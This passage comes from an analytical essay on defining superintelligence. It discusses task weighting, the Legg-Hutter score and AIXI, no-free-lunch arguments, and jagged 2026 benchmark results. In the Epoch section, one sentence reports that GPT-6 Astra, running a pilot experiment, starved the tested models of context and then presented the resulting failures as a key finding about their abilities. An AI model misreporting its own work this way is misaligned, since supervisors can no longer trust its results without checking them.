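Dominance also does not depend on how examiners space the marks. Lewis argues that test scores are usually a fair guide to who is better but a poor guide to how much better. Someone who scores six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Suppose the step from 70 to 95 in this example represents very little extra ability, so examiners change each 95 to a 75. A's average falls to about 66, below the experts, without any change in the weights. B stays ahead on all four tasks under any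 marking scheme that gives better work a higher mark.

The objection that intelligence has no single scale does not by itself refute superintelligence. Bostrom's definition requires comparing a system with people, and that comparison can have a clear answer even if most pairs of minds cannot be ranked. If A is better than B at some tasks and worse at others, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent. But the great variety of cognitive abilities does not rule out a system that exceeds people in all of them. Similarly, the land around Lhasa in Tibet is very uneven, but its valleys are higher than any mountain in Britain.

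### Which tasks to count, and how large a lead

Dominance avoids the problem of weights only once someone has decided which tasks to include, and leaving a task out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. If someone added a fifth task and B scored 69 on it, B would no longer dominate the experts, although its abilities would not have changed. On an unlimited list, no machine could dominate everyone, because the list would include tasks such as choosing a birthday present for one's own sister.

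The same difficulty affects a proposed replacement for AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence is too specialised to serve as a model of generality. They point out that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess by computer standards. They want AI researchers to aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do". But deciding which tasks are important is also a way of weighting them, so people who disagree about the weights will disagree about which tasks the goal includes.

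Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, but someone has to decide how many are too many. Counting them doesn't settle this, because the result depends on how finely the tasks are divided. A is ahead on proof, programming and translation but behind on persuasion, so it leads on three of the four tasks, or 75%. If the first three are each split into 20 specialities and A leads in all of them, it is ahead on 60 of 61 tasks, or 98%, which sounds like "virtually all". If only persuasion is split into 20 kinds and A is behind in every one, it is ahead on 3 of 23 tasks, or 13%.

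The weights do not have to be exact, however. People who disagree about them might still agree that none of the four tasks deserves a weight above 0.4. A's lowest possible score is then 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 40 = 73, so it beats the experts under every weighting that anyone in the discussion accepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a strong case that no one weighting is correct, but all the plausible weightings may still put some systems on the same side of the experts. The fewer and milder a system's weaknesses are, the more of these weightings put it ahead. Their argument is most damaging for a system like A, which is excellent at most things and poor at something that many people consider important.

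"Greatly" raises a different problem, because B dominates the experts but leads them by only half a point in persuasion, which nobody would call great. The minimum lead that would fix Chojecki's test also works here, as a threshold for each task. If the threshold is 90 on every task, A clears three and B clears none. This method brings back units within each task, but it doesn't require a common unit for converting points in proof into points in persuasion.

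Even performance on a single task is hard to measure in good units. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, describes the typical AI test as "a grab-bag of tasks" with a scoring rule, and argues that most such scores have no natural units. Lewis considers two measures that do, including the odds of winning. Those odds are a good measure of strength in games, but a model that beats another at a coding contest 999 times in 1,000 isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding, since it may be only slightly better each time.

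The other measure is time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The figure was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, that one update would have been a greater advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible and concludes that minutes must relate to capability less directly.

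People can recognise a large gap without a unit to measure it. A chess grandmaster is further ahead of a beginner than of another grandmaster, and this was obvious long before chess ratings existed. A machine that solved in a week what a whole field had failed to solve in decades would be "greatly" better at that kind of problem on any reasonable reading. The lack of units matters most for small and moderate leads, where the verdict depends on the chosen threshold.

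Some popular claims about superintelligence assume more than that machines would be clearly ahead of people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a quantity, though Good's argument for an intelligence explosion could use something easier to measure, such as the speed of AI research. The chimpanzee comparison requires more, because it treats the gap between chimpanzees and people as equal to the gap between people and machines. Lewis notes that even on an IQ test, the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the designers of the scale stipulated it. There is no agreed scale that runs from chimpanzees through people to machines, so the chimpanzee comparison lacks even a stipulated equality.

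## General intelligence as a mathematical measure

A single intelligence score needs weights, and in an ordinary test battery someone has to choose them. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid that choice in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They turned their informal definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", into a formula that covers every task a computer could set and takes its weights from the theory of computation. The resulting Legg-Hutter score applies to people, animals and machines. If its weights were neutral, it would be the single scale that critics of the linear model think is impossible.

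### The Legg-Hutter score

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern, because the environment's rule for giving rewards defines the goal.

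The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | one environment, including its rule for paying rewards |
| E | all computable environments (those a computer could simulate) whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
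| V(π, μ) | the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| Σ | the instruction to add up the results |
| Υ(π) | the agent's score |

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because equal weights across infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial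 Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

Complexity here is different from difficulty. An environment with intricate rules is complex, but it is also very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

The weights fall so fast that a specialist scores almost nothing. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add 2^(−1000), or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter therefore place IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that records which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. The basic program has at least slight success in many simple environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter consider this the right result for a measure of *general* intelligence.

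But the same arithmetic makes the score a poor test for superintelligence. Practising law or running a hospital would surely take far more than 1,000 bits to describe. If two agents differed only on a trillion tasks of at least 1,000 bits each, their scores would differ by less than 10⁻²⁸⁸, even if one failed every task and the other did them all perfectly. An agent that good at law would probably also do better in simpler environments, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

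No one knows what a human would score on this measure. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. If so, a machine could beat the human score without coming close to meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

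Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It chooses each action in three steps:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability, using the same weights as the score.
2. It updates these probabilities after each observation, so that environments that predicted the observation gain and the others lose.
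3. It considers all possible futures, works out which plan has the highest expected reward across the remaining hypotheses, and takes the first action in that plan.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. Early on, when many hypotheses are still plausible, gathering information often leads to higher rewards later, so exploratory actions can rank highest in the third step.

AIXI is optimal only on average. Genewein and colleagues stress that it doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all of them under these weights. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone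 who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Yes was still the intelligent choice, because a rule that always rewards yes is simpler than one with an exception for the thirteenth note.

No computer can run AIXI. To find an environment's complexity, a computer would have to check whether any shorter program also describes it. Some of those programs never finish, and no general method can identify all the ones that don't, so the search can go on forever. Even if the complexities were known, working through all possible futures would be impractical. Programs that approximate AIXI exist and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

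However, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their proof uses a version of the score that gives later rewards less weight. An agent could follow a stored table of AIXI's moves for a fixed number of rounds and then act arbitrarily, because the remaining rewards would barely affect its score. The proof doesn't help engineers build such an agent, since nobody could compile the table without running AIXI. But it does show that the theory sets no limit below AIXI's score on how well a machine can do.

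Nobody can calculate the score, which some would call a defect. Legg and Hutter compare their measure to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians test for many common ones, and the definition explains what the tests are meant to detect. An intelligence test could similarly generate environments at random and weight the results by complexity, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call building a practical test "not straightforward".

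### How the score depends on the reference machine

The more serious problem is that an environment's complexity depends on the programming language used. The formula uses one particular language, or "reference machine", but the theory provides no rule for choosing it.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. In one language, the shortest program for the maze is 2 bits long and the shortest for the card game is 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A always earns the full reward in the maze and nothing in the card game, and agent B does the reverse. A second language has a built-in command for card games but none for mazes, so the two lengths are swapped.

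| Reference language | Weight of the maze | Weight of the card game | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Second | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Although neither agent has changed, A is eight times as intelligent as B in the first language and one-eighth as intelligent as B in the second.

The choice of language can greatly change an environment's weight, although the usual defence is that it hardly matters. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with an interpreter, a translating program of fixed length, so complexities in the two languages can differ by at most the interpreter's length. In the example, an interpreter of three bits would be enough. A few bits are trivial in the complexity of a long file, but every bit doubles or halves an environment's weight. An interpreter of 100 bits, tiny by the standards of real software, could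 change a weight by a factor of more than 10³⁰.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Eight years later, Hutter and Leike showed what can happen when the choice of machine is unrestricted. They chose one that gives a very short program to an environment where an agent that breaks a certain rule never receives reward again. An AIXI built on this machine starts out believing that the penalty is probably real. As long as following the rule earns a reasonable amount of reward, AIXI never breaks it, and so never finds out whether the penalty exists. If the task is to predict a series of zeros and ones and the rule gets only every third one right, AIXI will be right a third of the time, while an agent that tossed a coin would be right about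 half the time.

The score is just as easy to manipulate through the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to the full reward. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores almost nothing and any agent that makes a different first move scores nearly 1. They also prove that for every computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes.

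These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to identify them by how easily other machines can simulate them, and found that the calculation has no solution. One could instead accept only machines with a short interpreter on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

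*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that better exploration can reduce AIXI's problem. An agent that sometimes tested the threat would learn that it was empty. Exploration would improve the agent's behaviour, but the weights in the score would still depend on the machine.

The score therefore replaces many arbitrary weights with one arbitrary choice, the reference machine. This is some progress, since a system that scored higher than another in every ordinary programming language would have a strong claim to be more intelligent, even if it scored lower on a machine designed to put it at a disadvantage. However, nobody can calculate the scores needed to make this comparison.

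Dominance, which requires a system to do at least as well as another on every task, cannot replace weights here. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, someone can design an environment that leads them to the point where their actions first differ, then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. The same holds for a person and a machine, so a definition of superintelligence has to exclude such environments, as Bostrom's does by referring to "domains of interest".

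### The no free lunch theorem

A second mathematical result seems to threaten the idea of general intelligence. The best-known no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, concerns programs that learn from examples. Suppose a program sees the right answers for some items and must sort the rest into two classes. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem as saying that every learner, averaged over all such problems, gets exactly 50% of the unseen items right.

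A case with three items shows why. Each item is either a yes or a no, so there are eight possible sets of answers. A learner sees the first two answers and guesses the third. If it sees "yes, yes", two of the eight sets are still possible, one ending in yes and the other in no. A learner that expects the pattern to continue is right in the first, and a learner that expects it to break is right in the second. Whatever the first two answers are, any guess is right in one of the two remaining sets, so every learner is right in four of the eight.

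The proof depends on a uniform average, which treats every possible set of answers as equally likely. Under that assumption, the items a learner has seen contain no information about the ones it hasn't. For example, a learner that had found bread nourishing every day so far would have no reason to expect it to be nourishing tomorrow.

A related theorem, which doesn't use the uniform average, shows that for every learner there is some problem on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly. This rules out a learner that is best at everything, but a learner could still be very good at all the problems that ever come up.

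### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues use no free lunch in their case against AGI. They require a definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and they argue that existing definitions each fail at least one of these requirements. If "general" means able to do anything computable, the goal is not feasible, because no single algorithm works best for every problem. They also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so it will lose to a system that concentrates on a few. If "general" means only as broad as a human, they consider the definition inconsistent, because humans are specialists in what helped their ancestors to survive. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as not feasible.

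Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect specialised systems to produce the best results, and argue that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry.

The mathematical part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Legg and Hutter had already replied in 2007 that the standard no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to their score, because it doesn't weight all problems equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) goes further and shows that some learners are better than others overall if simpler problems have more weight. A scale also doesn't become infeasible just because nobody can reach the top. Legg and Hutter's definition sets no pass mark, so an agent can be more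 or less intelligent without being good at everything.

Many tasks don't need their own share of energy, although the argument from resources assumes that each one does. A child who has learned long multiplication can do infinitely many sums without further learning. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help if the tasks have a common structure, but point out that it can hurt when the tasks compete for a model's capacity.

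A lot therefore depends on how much structure real tasks share, which is partly an empirical question. Goldblum and colleagues studied it using compression. A set of answers that follows a pattern can be compressed into a smaller file, while a set drawn uniformly at random almost never can. The chance of shortening a random string by even 20 bits is less than one in 500,000. The researchers found that real image recognition data and tables of figures could both be compressed substantially. They also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into "images" and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned to make useful predictions, although the tables had no visual structure.

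The history of AI also favours broader systems. Goldblum and colleagues observe that programs built for a single kind of task have given way to a few general designs, particularly the transformer, which underlies current language models. Genewein and colleagues report that leading models have recently produced new mathematics, translated 500,000 lines of software into another programming language, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Goldfeder and colleagues can point to AlphaFold as a counterexample, since it is a specialised program that transformed the prediction of protein shapes.

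None of this proves that the world will keep having simple patterns. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the uniform assumption "misguided" for real situations, but it also acknowledges an old difficulty. The main reason to trust past patterns is that trusting them has worked before, which is circular. This can't count against superintelligence in particular, because in a world without patterns people could not learn anything either, and both human and machine would be right half the time.

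Superintelligence also requires much less than the generality that Goldfeder and colleagues attack. A superintelligence only has to beat humans at tasks that matter to people, and doesn't have to beat every specialised machine. An AI that could both predict how proteins fold and do laundry might be worse at each than the best specialist program and still be far better than any person at both. It could also run the specialist programs, much as a person uses a calculator.

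This narrower aim weakens the theory. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, and that AIXI is certain to win only once the set is broad enough. They also consider restricting the score to tasks of present and future human interest, but note that doing so strictly would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. The score would then measure something closer to what people care about, but there would no longer be a mathematical reason for its choice of tasks.

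Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that their charge of inconsistency is only about a word, and answer that words matter when they define a field's goal. That may be a good reason to stop calling human-level AI "general", but it leaves Bostrom's definition unaffected, since that definition does not extend to all possible tasks. SAI is stricter than Bostrom's definition in one respect, because it must be able to exceed humans at *any* task they can do, even noughts and crosses.

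The main difference is that SAI concerns what a system can learn, while Bostrom's definition concerns how well it performs. A new system that could master any profession within a week might qualify as SAI before it had learned any. Comparing systems by how fast they learn still requires deciding how much weight to give each task, since one system might learn languages faster and another might learn surgery faster.

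### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, asks whether anyone can define AGI without saying which tasks it should be good at. The proposed definition has nine requirements. For example, a system must succeed on most tasks, learn new ones quickly, benefit from past experience and cope with small changes. Every requirement depends on four things that someone has to specify:

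- the family of possible tasks
- how often each task comes up, which Majumdar calls the task distribution
- how to measure performance
- how much time, computing power and other resources the system may use

The central theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one task distribution and fail under another. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the system does well, then on one it does badly. The earlier example of the maze and the card game works the same way, except that there the choice of programming language determines the weights. Majumdar concludes that a claim such as "this system is an AGI" is undefined, rather than false, until someone supplies the missing details.

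A second theorem, on fragility, holds that if a system can't do some task, it can lose the status of AGI when the frequency of tasks changes. Majumdar describes the change needed as arbitrarily small, but the proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. If an AGI may fail 5% of its tasks, a system that currently fails none would still qualify if a task it can't do came to make up 4% of the total. The theorem on robustness has a similar gap. Its conclusion that a disturbance breaks the guarantee if it harms performance on any share of the tasks follows only if the definition tolerates no failures.

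Majumdar also argues that no computer program could correctly decide for every possible system whether it is an AGI, so no system could certify itself this way. The argument relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no program can decide such questions about the behaviour of all other programs. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's definition limits the resources of every system. With a finite list of tasks and a fixed time limit, an examiner could in principle run the system on each task and check the results. Particular cases can also be easy even when no general procedure exists. For example, no method can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop, but a program that only prints one word clearly will.

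Majumdar dismisses "human-level intelligence" as a "sociological comparison" because people differ greatly from one another and there is no standard set of tasks or resources on which to compare them with a machine. This is a fair criticism of the phrase alone, but it doesn't show that the comparison is impossible. Speed is also relative, but "60 kilometres an hour" is clear once everyone knows it is measured relative to the road. DeepMind's standard provides much of what Majumdar asks for by specifying the size of the human group and the time and tools it has, but it leaves open how much each task should count.

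One of Majumdar's theorems suggests how much a definition can establish without specifying how to weight the tasks. For a finite list of tasks, the lowest average a system can have under any weighting is its result on its worst task. Likewise, its lowest possible average lead over people is its lead on the task where that lead is smallest. System B outperformed the experts on every task, so it came out ahead under every weighting.

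Majumdar considers a definition based on the worst task and rejects it, because adding a single adversarially chosen task to the list would disqualify any system. Under Bostrom's "virtually all", a system could fail that task and still qualify. But limiting how much such exceptions can count requires at least a rough idea of the task distribution.

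## Uneven abilities in current AI systems

The AI systems of late 2026 have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, yet they can still miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. This unevenness, or jaggedness, makes Bostrom's criterion of "virtually all domains" hard to apply in practice. Whether a system meets it depends on which tasks count and whether the system has to succeed once, usually or every time.

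### Mathematics and physics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. OpenAI therefore had something to publish on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

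There is no human score for this list because nobody has given a group of mathematicians the same 4,000 problems. For the open problems, the comparison is with a whole field that had not yet solved them. Finding solutions to all ten problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller release before the October one, would have cost about $2,000 at the rates OpenAI charges for its Sol model. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

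In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, from fluid flow to quantum gravity. An agent here is a model with tools for searching the web and running code. Specialists supplied the problems, often by changing some parameters in a calculation from one of their own recent papers, so that nobody could look up or guess the answer. Each agent took the whole test once with web search and once without.

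| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost less than $3 per problem. It failed one problem, which gave a curve and required an equation that would produce it, and no other model solved that problem either. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, until the specialists found errors in their own solutions.

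The human baseline is only an estimate. Chandra and colleagues judge that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. Astra therefore has much more breadth than any individual, but within each specialty it may only match the best person. This makes it similar to the system at expert level in every field at once. Such a system falls short of superintelligence under most of the definitions that require a wide margin.

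Another physics test gave much lower scores. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 about what would follow if the theoretical conditions changed. Five models solved 49% to 68% of the derivations and, without access to outside material, 19% to 74% of the altered problems. The difference from TheoPhysEval could come from the models, the problems or the marking. Chandra and colleagues checked only the final number, while Zhang and colleagues marked the steps and found conceptual errors and missing arguments.

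Calculations with checkable answers also come late in research. Someone first has to find a question worth asking, and often has to replace it with an easier one that is still interesting. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are bad at changing direction in this way, and when they invent problems, they dwell on details that physicists would find dull. The researchers acknowledge that they can't quantify this impression.

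### Research judgment, easy questions and office work

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and measured how often they preferred the same proposal as experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for a coin toss. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026).

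In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz notes that the decline appears once the test no longer allows a shortcut, and that it may reflect a different research philosophy rather than worse judgment. The human figure of 77% suggests that people disagree about these proposals too. However, *IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence that the difference is more than a matter of preference. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated its unusual ideas, those that differed from what researchers went on to pursue, as less feasible and less likely to succeed than unusual ideas in human papers.

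Judging research is hard for people too, but models also do poorly at some tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that need only common sense or ordinary perception, such as how many mugs have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three variations (Faisal, 2026: *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). An original question qualified only if at least one of five models available in the spring got it wrong at least once in four tries.

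The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

Because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly, the results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The exam's human standard is also loose, since it covers tasks that most people can complete, though not everyone will every time.

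*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions that require looking around a picture step by step, for example to count tangled loops. It reports measured scores for three people and six models from mid-2026. The people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5% despite its strong results in coding and reasoning. Three people is a small sample, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Newer models may do better.

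Even those three people made mistakes. If such mistakes fell at random, someone who was right 96.1% of the time would answer four questions in a row correctly only about 85% of the time, which is close to the leading models' consistent score on Humanity's First Exam. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a machine's consistency score is weak evidence about superintelligence until people have taken the same test under the same rule.

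In October, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% meant the work was good enough for Epoch to hand the task over to AI entirely, so the baseline is the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not their average score. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

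They point out that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't put the models 65% of the way to doing the job, because those requirements may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor would have to notice the mistake before the rest of the work was any use.

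In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. A single score for general ability would not show this difference, since the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of many standard tests.

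### Best, average and worst-case performance

A system's best-case performance is what it can do with several tries or ideal tools. Its average performance is what a user can expect from one ordinary attempt, and its worst-case performance is how well it does when someone looks for conditions that make it fail. On Humanity's First Exam, the top five models solved every family of questions when they had four tries, so their best-case score was 100%.

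A model's tools can affect its score as much as extra attempts. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive games, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the test's standard set, according to Fortune (2026). Models are also less consistent on professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test on real spreadsheets and reports in which GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

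The best-known example of a large gap between average and worst-case performance comes from the board game Go. By 2022, the program KataGo was far stronger than any human in normal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat to which KataGo responded too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

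In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair the weakness: training on hand-built positions that show the trick, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations of the ring trick.

Whether KataGo "greatly exceeds" humans at Go therefore depends on the opponent. The fatal positions almost never come up in normal games, so they hardly affect its average result against ordinary players, but someone who knows the trick can create them in nearly every game. KataGo also fails Arbital's test of efficiency in those games, because a person can reliably find a better plan than KataGo's.

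Bostrom's term "cognitive performance" does not specify which kind of performance counts. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform people "reliably", which excludes a system that succeeds only occasionally. But in mathematics, best-case performance may be enough. A model that fails on ten of eleven problems is still extremely useful if a computer can check its proofs, because its failures do little harm when nobody has to rely on them. Few other domains have such an easy and certain check.

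At the other extreme, a definition could require a system to have no exploitable weakness at all. This would probably rule out every possible mind, and certainly people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people on everyday reasoning and then repeated the questions. Those who had got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again, so guessing or inattention cannot fully explain their errors. Someone could build an exam from such questions that people would consistently fail.

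Average performance is a more sensible requirement, provided that it weights mistakes by the harm they do. A system that made fewer prescribing errors than doctors would not be better at prescribing if its errors were usually fatal. The average must also cover the conditions in which the system would be used. In persuasion, computer security or military strategy, these include opponents who have studied the system and choose their moves accordingly. A superintelligence should still outperform people against such opponents, or at least be no easier to exploit than people are when an attacker has the same time and access.

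*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding an irrelevant detail to graduate economics problems reduced the accuracy of 38 language models from 55% to 44%. This drop would be evidence of a weakness relative to human economists only if the same details distracted economists less.

### Are the gaps closing?

Several gaps have narrowed quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animation, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent managed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. Fable 5 later reached 15.8% with better supporting software, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's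 new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that work.

If this continues, the remaining weaknesses will disappear one by one, and a system will eventually surpass people in virtually all domains despite uneven progress. The leading models' score of 96% or more on questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong fits this view. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a question qualified even if only one of the five earlier models had got it wrong once.

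Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead expect new gaps to keep appearing, because AI systems work differently from brains. The falling scores on TASTE are some evidence for this. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost an AGI, but finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, writes of GPT-6.2 Astra that "its brain gets smart, but its head gets dumb", meaning that it became more intelligent but in many ways less useful. He had earlier remarked that AI's persuasiveness seemed to have improved little in 2026. These are one user's impressions, but they concern abilities that standard tests often miss.

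The cause of a shared weakness is hard to identify. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that different language models make very similar mistakes, which suggests a common source in their design or training. But people make some of the same mistakes, so differences between machines and brains don't explain every failure. In Go, the weakness remained after researchers changed the type of network, so one particular architecture is unlikely to be the cause.

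Test results alone can't easily settle the matter, because researchers design new tests around whatever current models get wrong. Under either view, models would get perfect scores on old tests and fail parts of new ones. A better measure would use a large sample of tasks that people actually do, fixed in advance and chosen without looking at how models perform. Researchers would test people and models under the same conditions and track the share of tasks on which people remained ahead.

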